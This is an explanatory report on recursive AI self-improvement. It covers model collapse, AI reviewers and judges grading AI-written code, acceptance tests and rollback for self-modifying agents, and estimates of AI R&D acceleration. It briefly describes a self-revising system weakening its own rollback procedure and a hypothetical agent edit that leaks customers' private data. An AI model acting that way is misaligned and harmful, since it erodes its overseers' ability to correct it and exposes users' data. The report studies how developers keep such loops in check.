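Suppose 1% of the sentences people write contain a certain phrase. A model with exactly the right probabilities has a 37% chance of generating 100 sentences without the phrase. A new model trained only on those sentences may never use it, and then no later model can learn it. Real training sets are much bigger, but they also contain much rarer things. If a tenth of each new training set comes from people, the phrase can return.

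Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the training data for the next model, error on real test data rose with every generation. When the stories were added to all the earlier data, including the originals, error stayed level or fell. Larger training sets explain only part of the difference, since models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

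The mathematical version uses simple linear models. Suppose one round of training on generated data adds one unit of error. If each round's data replace the previous data, ten rounds add ten units. If the data accumulate, round $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ units, because the new data make up a shrinking share of the total. Ten rounds then add about 1.55 units, and the total error added never exceeds 1.65 units.

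Hardt's July 2026 paper approaches the question differently. It assumes unlimited data, so rare phrases never disappear by chance, and asks what happens to errors that the first model already has. Let $P^*$ be the correct probabilities for the next word, $P_t$ the model's probabilities after $t$ rounds, and $\lambda$ the share of training data that the latest model generated. Then

$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^t\,(P_0 - P^*).$$

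If 10% of the data is real, a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. If none is real, the model copies itself and the error never changes. With unlimited data, training the model on its own outputs does not make it worse, so the damage in the phrase example comes entirely from the limited sample.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data protects against bad luck in sampling, but by Hardt's formula it also slows the correction of errors already in the pool. If 10% of each new batch is real and nobody discards old data, then in the long run halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. If each round instead uses only fresh real data and the latest model's outputs, in the same proportions, halving the error takes about seven rounds.

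Researchers still disagree about how much protection real data gives. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that making even 0.1% of the training data synthetic can halt a model's progress. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers argue that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement is over whether "collapse" means that a model stops improving or that it gets worse every generation, which is a much more serious problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes a middle position, treating collapse as inevitable without real data and citing a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

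Developers also rarely train on everything a model writes. If they keep only mathematical answers that a checker marked correct, the checker adds information the model did not have. None of these results directly covers training on filtered answers. Such training can still fail, as in the reinforcement learning runs that collapsed because of small differences between two engines.

This kind of shift is relatively easy to detect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues could see the decline by testing each generation on the original kind of data, and a developer can do the same before releasing a model. Undoing the damage is harder if generated text has already spread through the developer's data sources. A developer can prepare by keeping a dated copy of its human-written data.

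### AI-written code, AI reviewers and AI judges

A new coding agent's results depend on the code it works on, the tests and reviews its changes must pass, and the judge who decides whether it succeeded. Earlier versions of the agent can influence all of these.

Anthropic describes such a situation in its 2026 account of its own work. The earlier figure of more than 80% for the share of merged code written by Claude is probably an underestimate, because the company can't trace all of Claude's code. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs before they can be merged. A Claude judge also reads coding sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections.

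By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they used to.

These figures show that Claude has become a large part of the environment in which Anthropic develops and measures Claude, but not that this has distorted the measurements. Claude probably did improve a great deal over those six months, as outside benchmarks suggest. But changes in the success rate could also come from differences in the work or in how closely people check it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can make the rate fluctuate in the short term.

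Here is an invented example of how the measure could drift. An agent makes a serious mistake in 40% of sessions. Its users notice and correct three quarters of these mistakes, and the judge misses whatever the users miss, so the measured success rate is 70%. The users then come to trust the agent and notice only half of its mistakes. The measured rate rises to 80%, although the agent still makes a serious mistake in 40% of sessions.

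The figures for the automated reviewer have a similar limitation. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which it presents as mistakes that its expert engineers missed. As Claude writes more of the code, the reviewer will increasingly be checking for the kinds of mistake Claude makes. It might catch more of them because the code is familiar, or fewer because the writer and the reviewer tend to overlook the same things.

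Suppose the writer introduces 100 bugs and the reviewer catches a third of them, leaving 67. A new writer introduces only 80, but they are harder to recognise, so the reviewer catches a tenth of them and 72 get through. The new writer does better on a count of bugs before review but worse on a count after release.

Anthropic did check one of its other judges for bias. In a test of research judgement, a Claude judge compared a model's suggestion for the next step with what a researcher had done. The test used 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and the best model's suggestion won 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20%. So the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions, but it could still favour them somewhat, and the check provides little evidence about the judge of coding sessions.

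Developers can test an AI judge against human judgements or later events, such as whether merged code had to be repaired. But these checks take time, and human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that tries to relieve the bottleneck with more AI review will have less human judgement to test the AI judge against.

The quality of AI-written code also affects later versions. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. If that is right, the growing share of AI-written code won't necessarily leave the next agent with a more tangled codebase. Claude might even find code by earlier versions easier to work with, in which case the shift would help.

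### Harmless and helpful changes

Many of the changes a system causes are harmless, and some are the reason people use it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe schools that predict which students might not graduate in order to help those students. If the help works, the predictions will look too pessimistic.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a shift is good. Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% chance of returning, and follow-up care halves that to 20%. The model now looks inaccurate because the hospital acted on its predictions successfully. If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, it will predict 20% for these patients. If the hospital offers follow-up only to patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would then stop helping them, and their rate would go back to 40%.

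Fybish and Susnjak contrast readmission models with models that predict death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. Fybish and Susnjak propose that developers grade the strength of a model's influence separately from the severity of its impact, so that a strong but harmless effect isn't handled the same way as a dangerous one.

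Data that a model has influenced can also be useful. Rodemann and colleagues were surprised to find that retraining on a sample that has already reacted to a model can improve guarantees about how well the model will generalise.

The strength of the effect matters as much as its direction. In the video example, $\varepsilon$ strongly affects how many rounds it takes to get from zero to within 5% of the stable value. The last column assumes that each round takes 15 days, as in the earlier example of a loop that waits for users' tasks to settle.

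| $\varepsilon$ | Stable value | Rounds needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 2 | 30 days |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 75 days |
| 0.9 | 100 | 29 | 435 days |
| 1.2 | −50 | never gets there | – |

When sensitivity is low, a developer could almost ignore the feedback, because the first retrained prediction of 10 is already close to 11.1. The stable model is also nearly the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, provided that the theorem's assumptions about curvature hold and there is a limit on how fast the error can change with the data.

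A developer would therefore like to know $\varepsilon$ for each kind of change. It may be close to zero for a small prompt edit, but could be large for replacing the judge that scores every later version. Past adoptions give some evidence about $\varepsilon$, just as two updates revealed it in the video example. But Hardt shows that this calculation fails if the strength of the feedback, or the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, changes between rounds. Both probably will change at a company where the staff, tasks and agents all change from month to month.

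## Testing a modification that shifts its own test

A developer who doesn't know how strongly a modification will shift its own test can still limit the harm. The main options are to make smaller changes, release each change to a few users first, test again after adoption, or require a bigger lead before adopting a change. Under Premise 4, each of these has a significant drawback.

### Smaller changes

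Small steps help if a small change to the system causes only a small change in its situations. Sengupta's design, called SEA, relies on this when it updates its steering adapter, the component that chooses among strategy instructions. SEA has an allowance for how much worse the agent may get at earlier tasks, and it limits the size of each step to

$$\frac{\text{unused allowance}}{\varepsilon},$$

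where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the agent's situations to changes in the adapter. With an unused allowance of 0.05 and SEA's default $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the adapter can move by at most 0.25. If $\varepsilon$ were twice as large, the limit would be half as large.

Harness edits are harder to measure this way. SEA counts every harness edit as one unit, whether it rewords a sentence or replaces a tool. Small steps also don't protect against crossing a cutoff, such as the success rate at which a company stops reviewing code.

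Splitting a change into pieces makes each piece harder to test. Suppose an edit gains 5 points and changes 10% of the work, so the shift term could be as large as 10 points. Ten smaller edits might each gain half a point and change 1% of the work. The developer can now stop after any of the ten, but each edit's possible shift is still twice its gain. Detecting a gain one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many test tasks, so the ten tests together need about 1,000 times as many as the original test.

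### Staged release

A staged release applies the full modification but limits who receives it. If the developer chooses the first users at random and leaves the rest on the current system, the developer can see how people respond to the modified system and how the current one performs with similar people over the same period.

This works well when the response depends on each user's own experience, such as when a team gradually learns to trust its coding agent. But it can miss effects that appear only at scale. In the earlier example, the maintainers of other software projects stopped answering an agent's emails after thousands had arrived. A trial with 1% of users would have sent too few emails to bother anyone, so the reply rate would probably have stayed near 60%.

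The main drawback is the time it takes. If users' tasks take 14 days to settle, three trial stages take 42 days. A company with enough users could test many edits at once on separate groups and still adopt one every day. But if each version has to finish its trial before it writes the next one, fewer than nine generations fit in a year. Waiting therefore slows the recursive part of self-improvement much more than it slows the flow of separate improvements. A version could be allowed to write its successors while still on trial, but if the trial failed, the developer would have to deal with the successors too.

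### Rolling back a bad change

A trial limits harm only if the developer can withdraw the candidate. Within the harness, withdrawal depends mostly on good records. For example, if an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system can undo it only if there is a record of the original limit.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write harness edits for 600 tasks, along with instructions for undoing them. Of the 478 edits that improved the harness, 197 (41.2%) failed a check of whether the instructions would restore the earlier state from many different starting points. With a richer set of undo commands, the model repaired 180 of the 197.

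When possible, saving a copy of the affected parts worked even better. It restored all 300 test cases when other changes had affected different parts of the harness, but only 159 of 300 when they had affected the same part. An earlier edit is therefore harder to remove when a loop quickly builds new ones on top of it.

A bad edit can also survive in copies and successors. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls a rollback "scoped, not global" unless the copies and successors also pass the relevant tests. Pu and colleagues add that a system that can revise its own improvement process might weaken the rollback procedure.

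Restoring the old software does not undo the candidate's effects outside that software. It cannot make people forget a leaked file or bring back developers' habit of reviewing code carefully. Sah and colleagues exclude outside services from their method and say that irreversible effects need compensation instead. A company can refund a mistaken charge, for example, but some harms have no equivalent remedy. The incumbent also returns to conditions the candidate has changed, where it may do worse than it did before.

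Developers therefore have to prevent irreversible harm. They can withhold permission to send files or spend money during a trial, but the trial then provides no evidence about how the candidate would use that permission.

### Testing again after adoption

Retesting compares the old and modified versions on tasks that arrive after adoption. For instance, a company could run the old version on a random 5% of new tasks and check whether the modified version still performs better. This can directly detect a reversal in their ranking, but not harm that affects both versions equally.

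Retesting on stored tasks is easier but can miss a gradual decline. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for themselves while an outside program decided which to keep. Where the program could replay old sessions, it kept a rule only if the rule helped with the failure that prompted it and lowered no measured score by 0.05 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 383 rules rejected after replay, 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that previously worked.

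These checks did not stop accepted rules from causing harm together. In one of the five settings with detailed records, the agent's average lead over an unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last. Over the same period, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, though each had passed its own test. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too much text for the agent to use well.

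The system also retested the whole set of rules but did not detect the decline. It replayed only stored sessions that had involved a failure and checked each one for a drop of at least 0.05, whereas the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Replaying an old session also might not recreate the crowded context the agent now worked in.

### A penalty for shift

SEA tries to allow for the shift before adoption. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds and gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. Let $R$ be the incumbent's rewards and $R'$ the candidate's. Sengupta's rule accepts the candidate if

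$$\underbrace{\text{lower}_{\delta_k}(R'-R)}_{\text{lower bound on the gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\, W_1(R',R)}_{\text{penalty for shift}} \;\ge\; -\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

The lower bound is the average gain minus a margin for sampling noise, and it stays valid however often the system checks the results. As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the error allowance $\delta_k$ shrinks with each test. Here it falls from about 3.1% for the first test to 0.03% for the tenth.

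$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of rewards. It equals the average gap between rewards of the same rank when each set is sorted from lowest to highest. SEA multiplies this distance by $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 by default in this rule.

SEA requires the lower bound on the gain, after the penalty, to be at least $-\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, which is −0.02 by default. This does not require proof of an improvement, so small losses could add up, as in bio-creep. If the incumbent's own results have been drifting, SEA also subtracts the noise allowance a second time.

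Suppose the incumbent earns 0.6 on every task. The candidate earns 1.0 on 60% of tasks and 0.2 on the other 40%, for an average of 0.68. By Sengupta's formula, a first test with about 1,460 tasks has a noise allowance of 0.09, so the lower bound on the candidate's gain is 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01. This is above −0.02, so SEA would accept the candidate without the penalty. But when the two sets of rewards are sorted and paired, every pair differs by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. This lowers the bound to −0.05, so SEA rejects the candidate.

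A candidate that earned 0.68 on every task would have the same average gain. Its distance would be only 0.08 and its penalty 0.008, which gives −0.018, so SEA would accept it. The penalty therefore favours gains spread evenly across tasks over changes that help a lot on some tasks and hurt on others. This is reasonable, since a later shift towards the tasks where an uneven candidate does worse could cancel its average gain.

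But the distance compares rewards earned in the test and doesn't measure how the work will change after adoption. The earlier coding agent led by 73% to 66% on the old mix of tasks, then lost by 45% to 50% on the mix its adoption brought about. With pass/fail rewards, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in pass rates, 0.07, and the penalty is 0.007. SEA would therefore accept the agent with a result of 0.063, even with unlimited test data. Rejecting it would take an $\varepsilon$ above about 1.3, and nobody could know that without knowing how developers would respond to the new agent.

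Sengupta acknowledges this gap. The correction requires a bound on $\varepsilon$, but in SEA someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, because there is no way to estimate it during a run with a guarantee on the estimate. The statistical parts have published proofs, but there is none for the combined loop, in which the system writes its own proposals and each accepted edit changes the distribution. Sengupta leaves open whether the limit on bad acceptances holds in that case.

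### SEA's results

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SEA solved 28 with GLM 5.2 and 34 with GPT-5.5, while the same setup with SEA's algorithms switched off solved 24 and 29. However, these runs left out the controller that applies the acceptance rule, so the gains are not evidence for or against the rule. One round of that controller took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other controllers combined.

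A separate run with GPT-5.5 used only that controller. It accepted no edits, so the agent kept its original harness, yet it solved 36 tasks, seven more than the comparison run with the algorithms off and two more than the full system. Because Sengupta ran each configuration only once, chance could easily explain the reported gains of four and five tasks.

Sengupta's formula may explain why the rule might accept nothing. On a single batch of 52 pass/fail tasks, the noise allowance for the first test is about 0.48, even with the formula tuned for that number of tasks. A candidate would need a lead of about 51 percentage points to pass. If the incumbent already solves 29 of the 52 tasks, the largest possible lead is 44 points, so even a perfect candidate would fail.

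### What ordinary checking costs

SEA's 90-minute rounds are an extreme case. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured more systematically how many tokens checking takes. It defines the RSI Tax as the tokens an agent uses trying to improve itself, including failed attempts, but not those it uses on its actual tasks. Verification is the part of the tax used to run old or new versions on completed tasks to decide which to keep.

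In the experiment, two models worked through a stream of 105 software repository tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks. Three of the methods compared test their candidate updates. A much simpler method keeps a note of at most 2,048 tokens about past failures, revises it after every four tasks if any recent task failed, and never tests the revision.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Verification as a share of the RSI Tax | Verification as a share of all tokens |
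|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | – | – |
| Untested notes | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% | 48% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% | 54% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% | 61% |

The methods that test their updates thus used about half of their tokens, or slightly more, on verification. If verification had required no tokens, the same total would have covered roughly 1.9 to 2.5 times as much work. That is a serious expense, but a well-funded company could afford it.

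Some of this token use was avoidable. Meta-Harness once used about 600,000 tokens testing a candidate it could not have accepted, because the incumbent already had a perfect score on the test tasks and the rule required a higher one. Keeping comparisons up to date took more tokens. On one command-line stream, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens retesting old versions as new tasks arrived, compared with 182 million on the tasks themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that this retesting came from their adaptation of EvoSkill, since the original uses a fixed set of test tasks.

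The untested notes did at least as well as the other methods in all four combinations of model and stream, but their lead was sometimes only a single task. Each combination used only one task order, so the ranking might change with repetition. The notes were also a mild self-modification, because they contained advice and added no permissions. Skipping testing would be riskier for an edit that lets an agent spend money.

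Other designs also reduce testing. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey article, describes one called ELITE. It combines compatible features from several versions of a coding agent without comparing their task scores in the loop. ELITE scored 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and took roughly a ninth of the time. It still checks that the code runs, and an outside test confirms the final result.

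All these figures are for ordinary testing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the order and content of the tasks did not depend on the agent, so nobody had to wait for users to react. Checking for self-induced shift requires that wait, and extra computing power can't shorten it much. Even without the wait, the checks in Tayebati and colleagues' system raised spending by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

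### When caution helps and when it stops progress

A stricter test often rejects good changes along with bad ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a lenient and a strict acceptance rule for agents that learn skills from trading tasks. The strict rule cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. It was no better at predicting which updates would help on unseen tasks, and was safer mainly because it accepted fewer updates.

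In this experiment, the strict rule still led to better average performance on unseen tasks. Only 9.3% of the updates accepted under the lenient rule had helped on such tasks, so rejecting most of them sacrificed little improvement. In the TRUST experiments, where most of the greedy rule's updates were real improvements, the strictest rules gave up most of the possible gain. How much caution slows a loop therefore depends heavily on how good its proposed updates are.

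Keeping the incumbent avoids any new harm from the candidate, but a system that always does this never improves. SEA reduces this drawback slightly by saving good solutions to individual tasks, even when it rejects the harness that produced them.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes cases in which the current program and every proposed replacement fail a safety check. A rule that keeps the current program whenever a replacement is rejected then leaves a program with a known fault running. The paper instead proposes returning to an older version that passes the current checks, or pausing the system if there isn't one.

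### A technical brake and a chosen one

Developers can also accept more risk. In an invented example, a loop proposes one edit a day. Each edit has a 70% chance of raising the score by 2 points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 3. A developer who takes 15 days to check each edit and keeps only the good ones expects to gain 2.8 points over 30 days. A developer who adopts every edit immediately expects to gain 0.5 points a day, or 15 points in total.

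The second developer avoided the delay by accepting the risk, and nine of the 30 edits will probably be harmful. This doesn't refute the argument that developers must choose between delay and risk. The careful company's slowdown comes from its own decision about how much evidence to require.

Now suppose a bad edit loses 5 points instead of 3. Adopting every edit then loses an average of 0.1 points a day, and the developer cannot fix this by accepting more risk. Progress requires better proposals or better tests, so this is a technical brake. In this example, the brake becomes technical once the average bad edit loses more than about 4.7 points.

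An average can also hide rare disasters. If one edit in 1,000 leads an agent to publish customers' private data, a fast loop could run for months with excellent results before such a leak happens. The developer might consider that risk worth taking, but the customers would bear much of the harm.

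## How much of plausible self-improvement falls in each class

Nobody has directly measured how much of AI self-improvement comes from changes that self-induced shift can spoil. Companies rarely publish how much each change contributed to a new model. The contributions also overlap, because a faster program may make a larger model affordable. Published figures for particular kinds of change still allow a rough estimate.

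This estimate divides self-modifications into three classes. An exempt change leaves every answer the same. A score-preserving change produces a different model that reaches the same score with less computing power. An exposed change alters the system's behavior in ways that can also change its later work, its training data or its test.

| Improvement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels that return identical numbers | Exempt | Every answer stays the same |
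| Kernels that round differently | Nearly exempt, but exposed in reinforcement learning | Small differences can build up when a model trains on its own answers |
| Serving with exact speculative decoding | Exempt | The output probabilities stay the same |
| Serving with lower-precision arithmetic | Score-preserving | Some answers change, though the average may not |
| Optimisers (the rules that adjust weights in training) | Score-preserving | Training ends with different weights |
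| Architectures (the layout of a model's calculations) | Score-preserving | The new model makes different mistakes |
| Better selection of human-written data | Score-preserving | The model learns different things, but no earlier version wrote the data |
| Data from the system's outputs or users | Exposed | The incumbent helps produce the data |
| Harness edits | Exposed, often weakly | The agent acts differently, and people may then use it differently |
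| Tools that shorten existing actions | Exposed, often weakly | The agent reaches the same states, but in different proportions |
| Network access, credentials and money | Exposed | The agent can reach new states, and outsiders can react |
| Longer autonomous runs | Exposed | The agent's early steps determine what it faces later |

Exposed changes can still turn out well. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, handled the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, on its own. Post-training is the later training stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An early mistake in such a run could affect every later step and end up in the new model, but the run might equally go as planned.

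### How much pure speedups can save

The best-known production figures come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that rewrites programs repeatedly and builds on the versions that score best. In 2025 its developers reported that it had sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

Amdahl's law explains why a large speedup saved so little. If a piece of code takes a fraction $f$ of the running time and becomes $\sigma$ times as fast, the total time falls by

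$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1.23$, the bracket is 0.187, so a 1% saving means the kernel took about $0.01/0.187 = 5.3\%$ of the training time. If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel took 23% less time, its share was 4.3%. Either way, a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5% of the training time.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. This rule is less clearly exempt, because where one job goes affects which machines are free for the next. The developers first tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, which could have become out of date once the rule was adopted. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results, so the shift did not invalidate the test in this case.

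Agarwal and colleagues, whose work on faulty kernel checks appeared earlier, also measured how much of the running time in seven real workloads AI-written kernels could affect. They excluded the time spent on overhead of some kinds and in the matrix multiplication, attention and convolution kernels that specialists had already tuned, and counted the rest as within reach. The final column below is their estimate of the realistic saving.

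| Workload | Running time within reach | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, answering | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, answering | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Recommender system, training | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommender system, answering | 58.2% | 8.6% |

Language models are a poor target for kernel optimisation because specialists have already worked hard on them, and the share of training time that better kernels could reduce shrinks as the models grow. The optimiser's updates took 18.2% of the training time for the 14-billion-parameter model. The chip's memory speed limits these updates, so a better kernel would hardly help.

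The estimated savings for language models are probably too high. They match what Amdahl's law gives when applied to the results for recommender kernels, where GPT-5.6 beat the existing code on 5 of 12 problems with a median speedup of 1.552 times. On the general benchmark, it beat the existing code on 22 of 56 problems with a median speedup of 1.235 times. The general benchmark results give savings of 0.7% to 1.3%, which fits the roughly 1% in the paper's summary.

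But the tuned kernels may still be improvable, since AlphaEvolve's 23% gain was on a matrix multiplication kernel. They take 85.9% of the 70-billion-parameter model's running time, so making them only 5% faster would save about 4.1% of it, more than the estimated saving from all the other kernels together.

The chips' peak arithmetic speed limits the total gain from exact speedups. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model used 38% to 43% of that peak, so software that carried out the same operations on the same chips could have been at most 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. Slower code leaves room for larger gains. If Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of training code kept the same operations, the original code must have run at less than 2% of peak speed.

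Changes that leave a model's outputs identical have produced larger gains in serving. In Google's original tests, speculative decoding made models generate text two to three times as fast. A company can collect most of that gain only once, though new chips and new models create further room for tuning.

### The same score from a different model

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Moonshot reported that the optimiser Muon needed about half as much computing power as the usual one to train an equally good language model. That saving is far larger than a 1% cut in training time. But the two optimisers produce different weights, and the resulting models are equally good only on average, so they may behave differently on particular inputs.

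Let $B(s)$ be the share of task $s$ in the benchmark, and let $d(s)$ again be the new model's lead over the old one on that task. Equal benchmark scores mean only that

$$\sum_s B(s)\,d(s) = 0,$$

whereas an exact speedup makes every $d(s)$ zero. Suppose two models each solve 80% of tasks but fail on entirely different ones. Each then solves 20% of tasks that the other fails. If a tenth of the work moves from tasks that only the new model solves to tasks that only the old one solves, the new model falls 20 points behind.

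A reversal that large is unlikely. Two models trained on similar data usually fail on many of the same tasks, and the work would have to shift specifically toward tasks that the new model fails and the old one doesn't. People also have little reason to use the new model differently if its score is the same and its behavior is similar. Score-preserving changes are therefore much less exposed to self-induced shift than a new permission is, though they lack the guarantee that comes with identical answers.

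They also account for most measured progress in training efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months). It measured computing power in arithmetic operations, so a kernel that does the same operations faster doesn't affect this estimate. Over the same period, using more computing power improved performance more than better methods did.

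Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which methods produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for the period. When they removed key innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. By comparing models of different sizes, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of it came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used.

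This makes the history a doubtful guide to self-improvement by many small changes. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Both accounts can be right, but if one rare idea supplied most of the efficiency gain, a self-improvement loop good at incremental work might not match the historical rate.

Price trends combine more causes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips, competition, exact serving speedups and smaller models that do the work of larger ones can all contribute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to more efficient algorithms after allowing for hardware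 and competition. That factor still includes some exact speedups of the serving software.

### An estimate of the shares

Gains in efficiency multiply, so their logarithms add. If exact speedups improve efficiency by a factor $a$ each year and score-preserving methods by a factor $b$, the exempt share of the combined gain is

$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln a + \ln b}.$$

Ho and colleagues' central estimate corresponds to a 2.8-fold gain a year, and their interval to a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. No comparable figure exists for exact speedups, so the table uses assumed gains of either 10% a year, which would take several successes on the scale of AlphaEvolve's, or 30%, which is generous.

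| Yearly gain from better training methods | Exempt share if speedups add 10% a year | Exempt share if speedups add 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 14% | 31% |
| 2.8-fold | 8% | 20% |
| 5.3-fold | 5% | 14% |

The higher rate, 30% a year, could not last long on the same chips, because software that starts at 40% of peak speed would reach 100% in about three and a half years. The table also leaves out harness edits, tools and longer runs, and including them would lower the exempt share further. Exempt changes supply perhaps a tenth of the gains from better software, and almost certainly less than a third.

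Self-induced shift doesn't necessarily slow the other nine tenths much. Developers compare most training methods on small models and fixed tests, without waiting for users to react. They can then put dozens of improvements into one new model and observe its users once. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model and waits 14 days to see how people respond before starting the next. Each generation then takes 104 days instead of 90, which slows the company by about 13%.

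The same wait would lengthen a faster loop by a much larger proportion. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, a 14-day wait would more than double the length of each generation.

### What happens to the computing power that a speedup saves

An exact speedup does not improve a model's answers. Capability increases only if somebody uses the saved compute for something else, such as a larger model, a longer training run or more attempts at each task. Training a larger model or training for longer produces a different model, which may change how people work with it. By this reasoning, exempt changes contribute to growing capability only by freeing compute for changes that are not exempt.

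The argument is correct about where the savings often go. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as depending on "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a speedup makes the same budget go 10% further, a developer can train a model with 10% more computing power. That model needs the same checks as one whose extra computing power came from buying new chips.

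But a developer can also spend the savings on research. Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. In Cotra's simple model of research, labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Write $L$ for labour and $E$ for the number of experiments the available chips can run. The rate at which researchers find better methods is then proportional to

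$$\sqrt{L \cdot E}.$$

An exact speedup of 10% raises this rate by 4.9%. A 2.5x speedup, close to the limit for Llama 3, raises it by 58%. The experiments can use fixed tests, so faster chips or code give faster results.

If each generation includes a wait for users, the benefit is smaller. A 58% faster research rate would cut a 90-day building time to 57 days. With the 14-day wait, each generation would take 71 days instead of 104, a 47% speedup. For a company that already needs only 10 days to build a model, each generation would take about 20 days instead of 24, a speedup of only 18%. Exact speedups therefore shorten each generation, but any remaining wait takes up a larger share of it.

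### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Adding up the effects of separate changes can miss how they interact. Measuring a company's overall progress directly avoids that problem, and METR attempted this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth in the earlier period.

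The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made in one year the progress that had earlier taken nearly two. The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data, as Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and different choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including unreleased models can change it too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

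When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the 1.9. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

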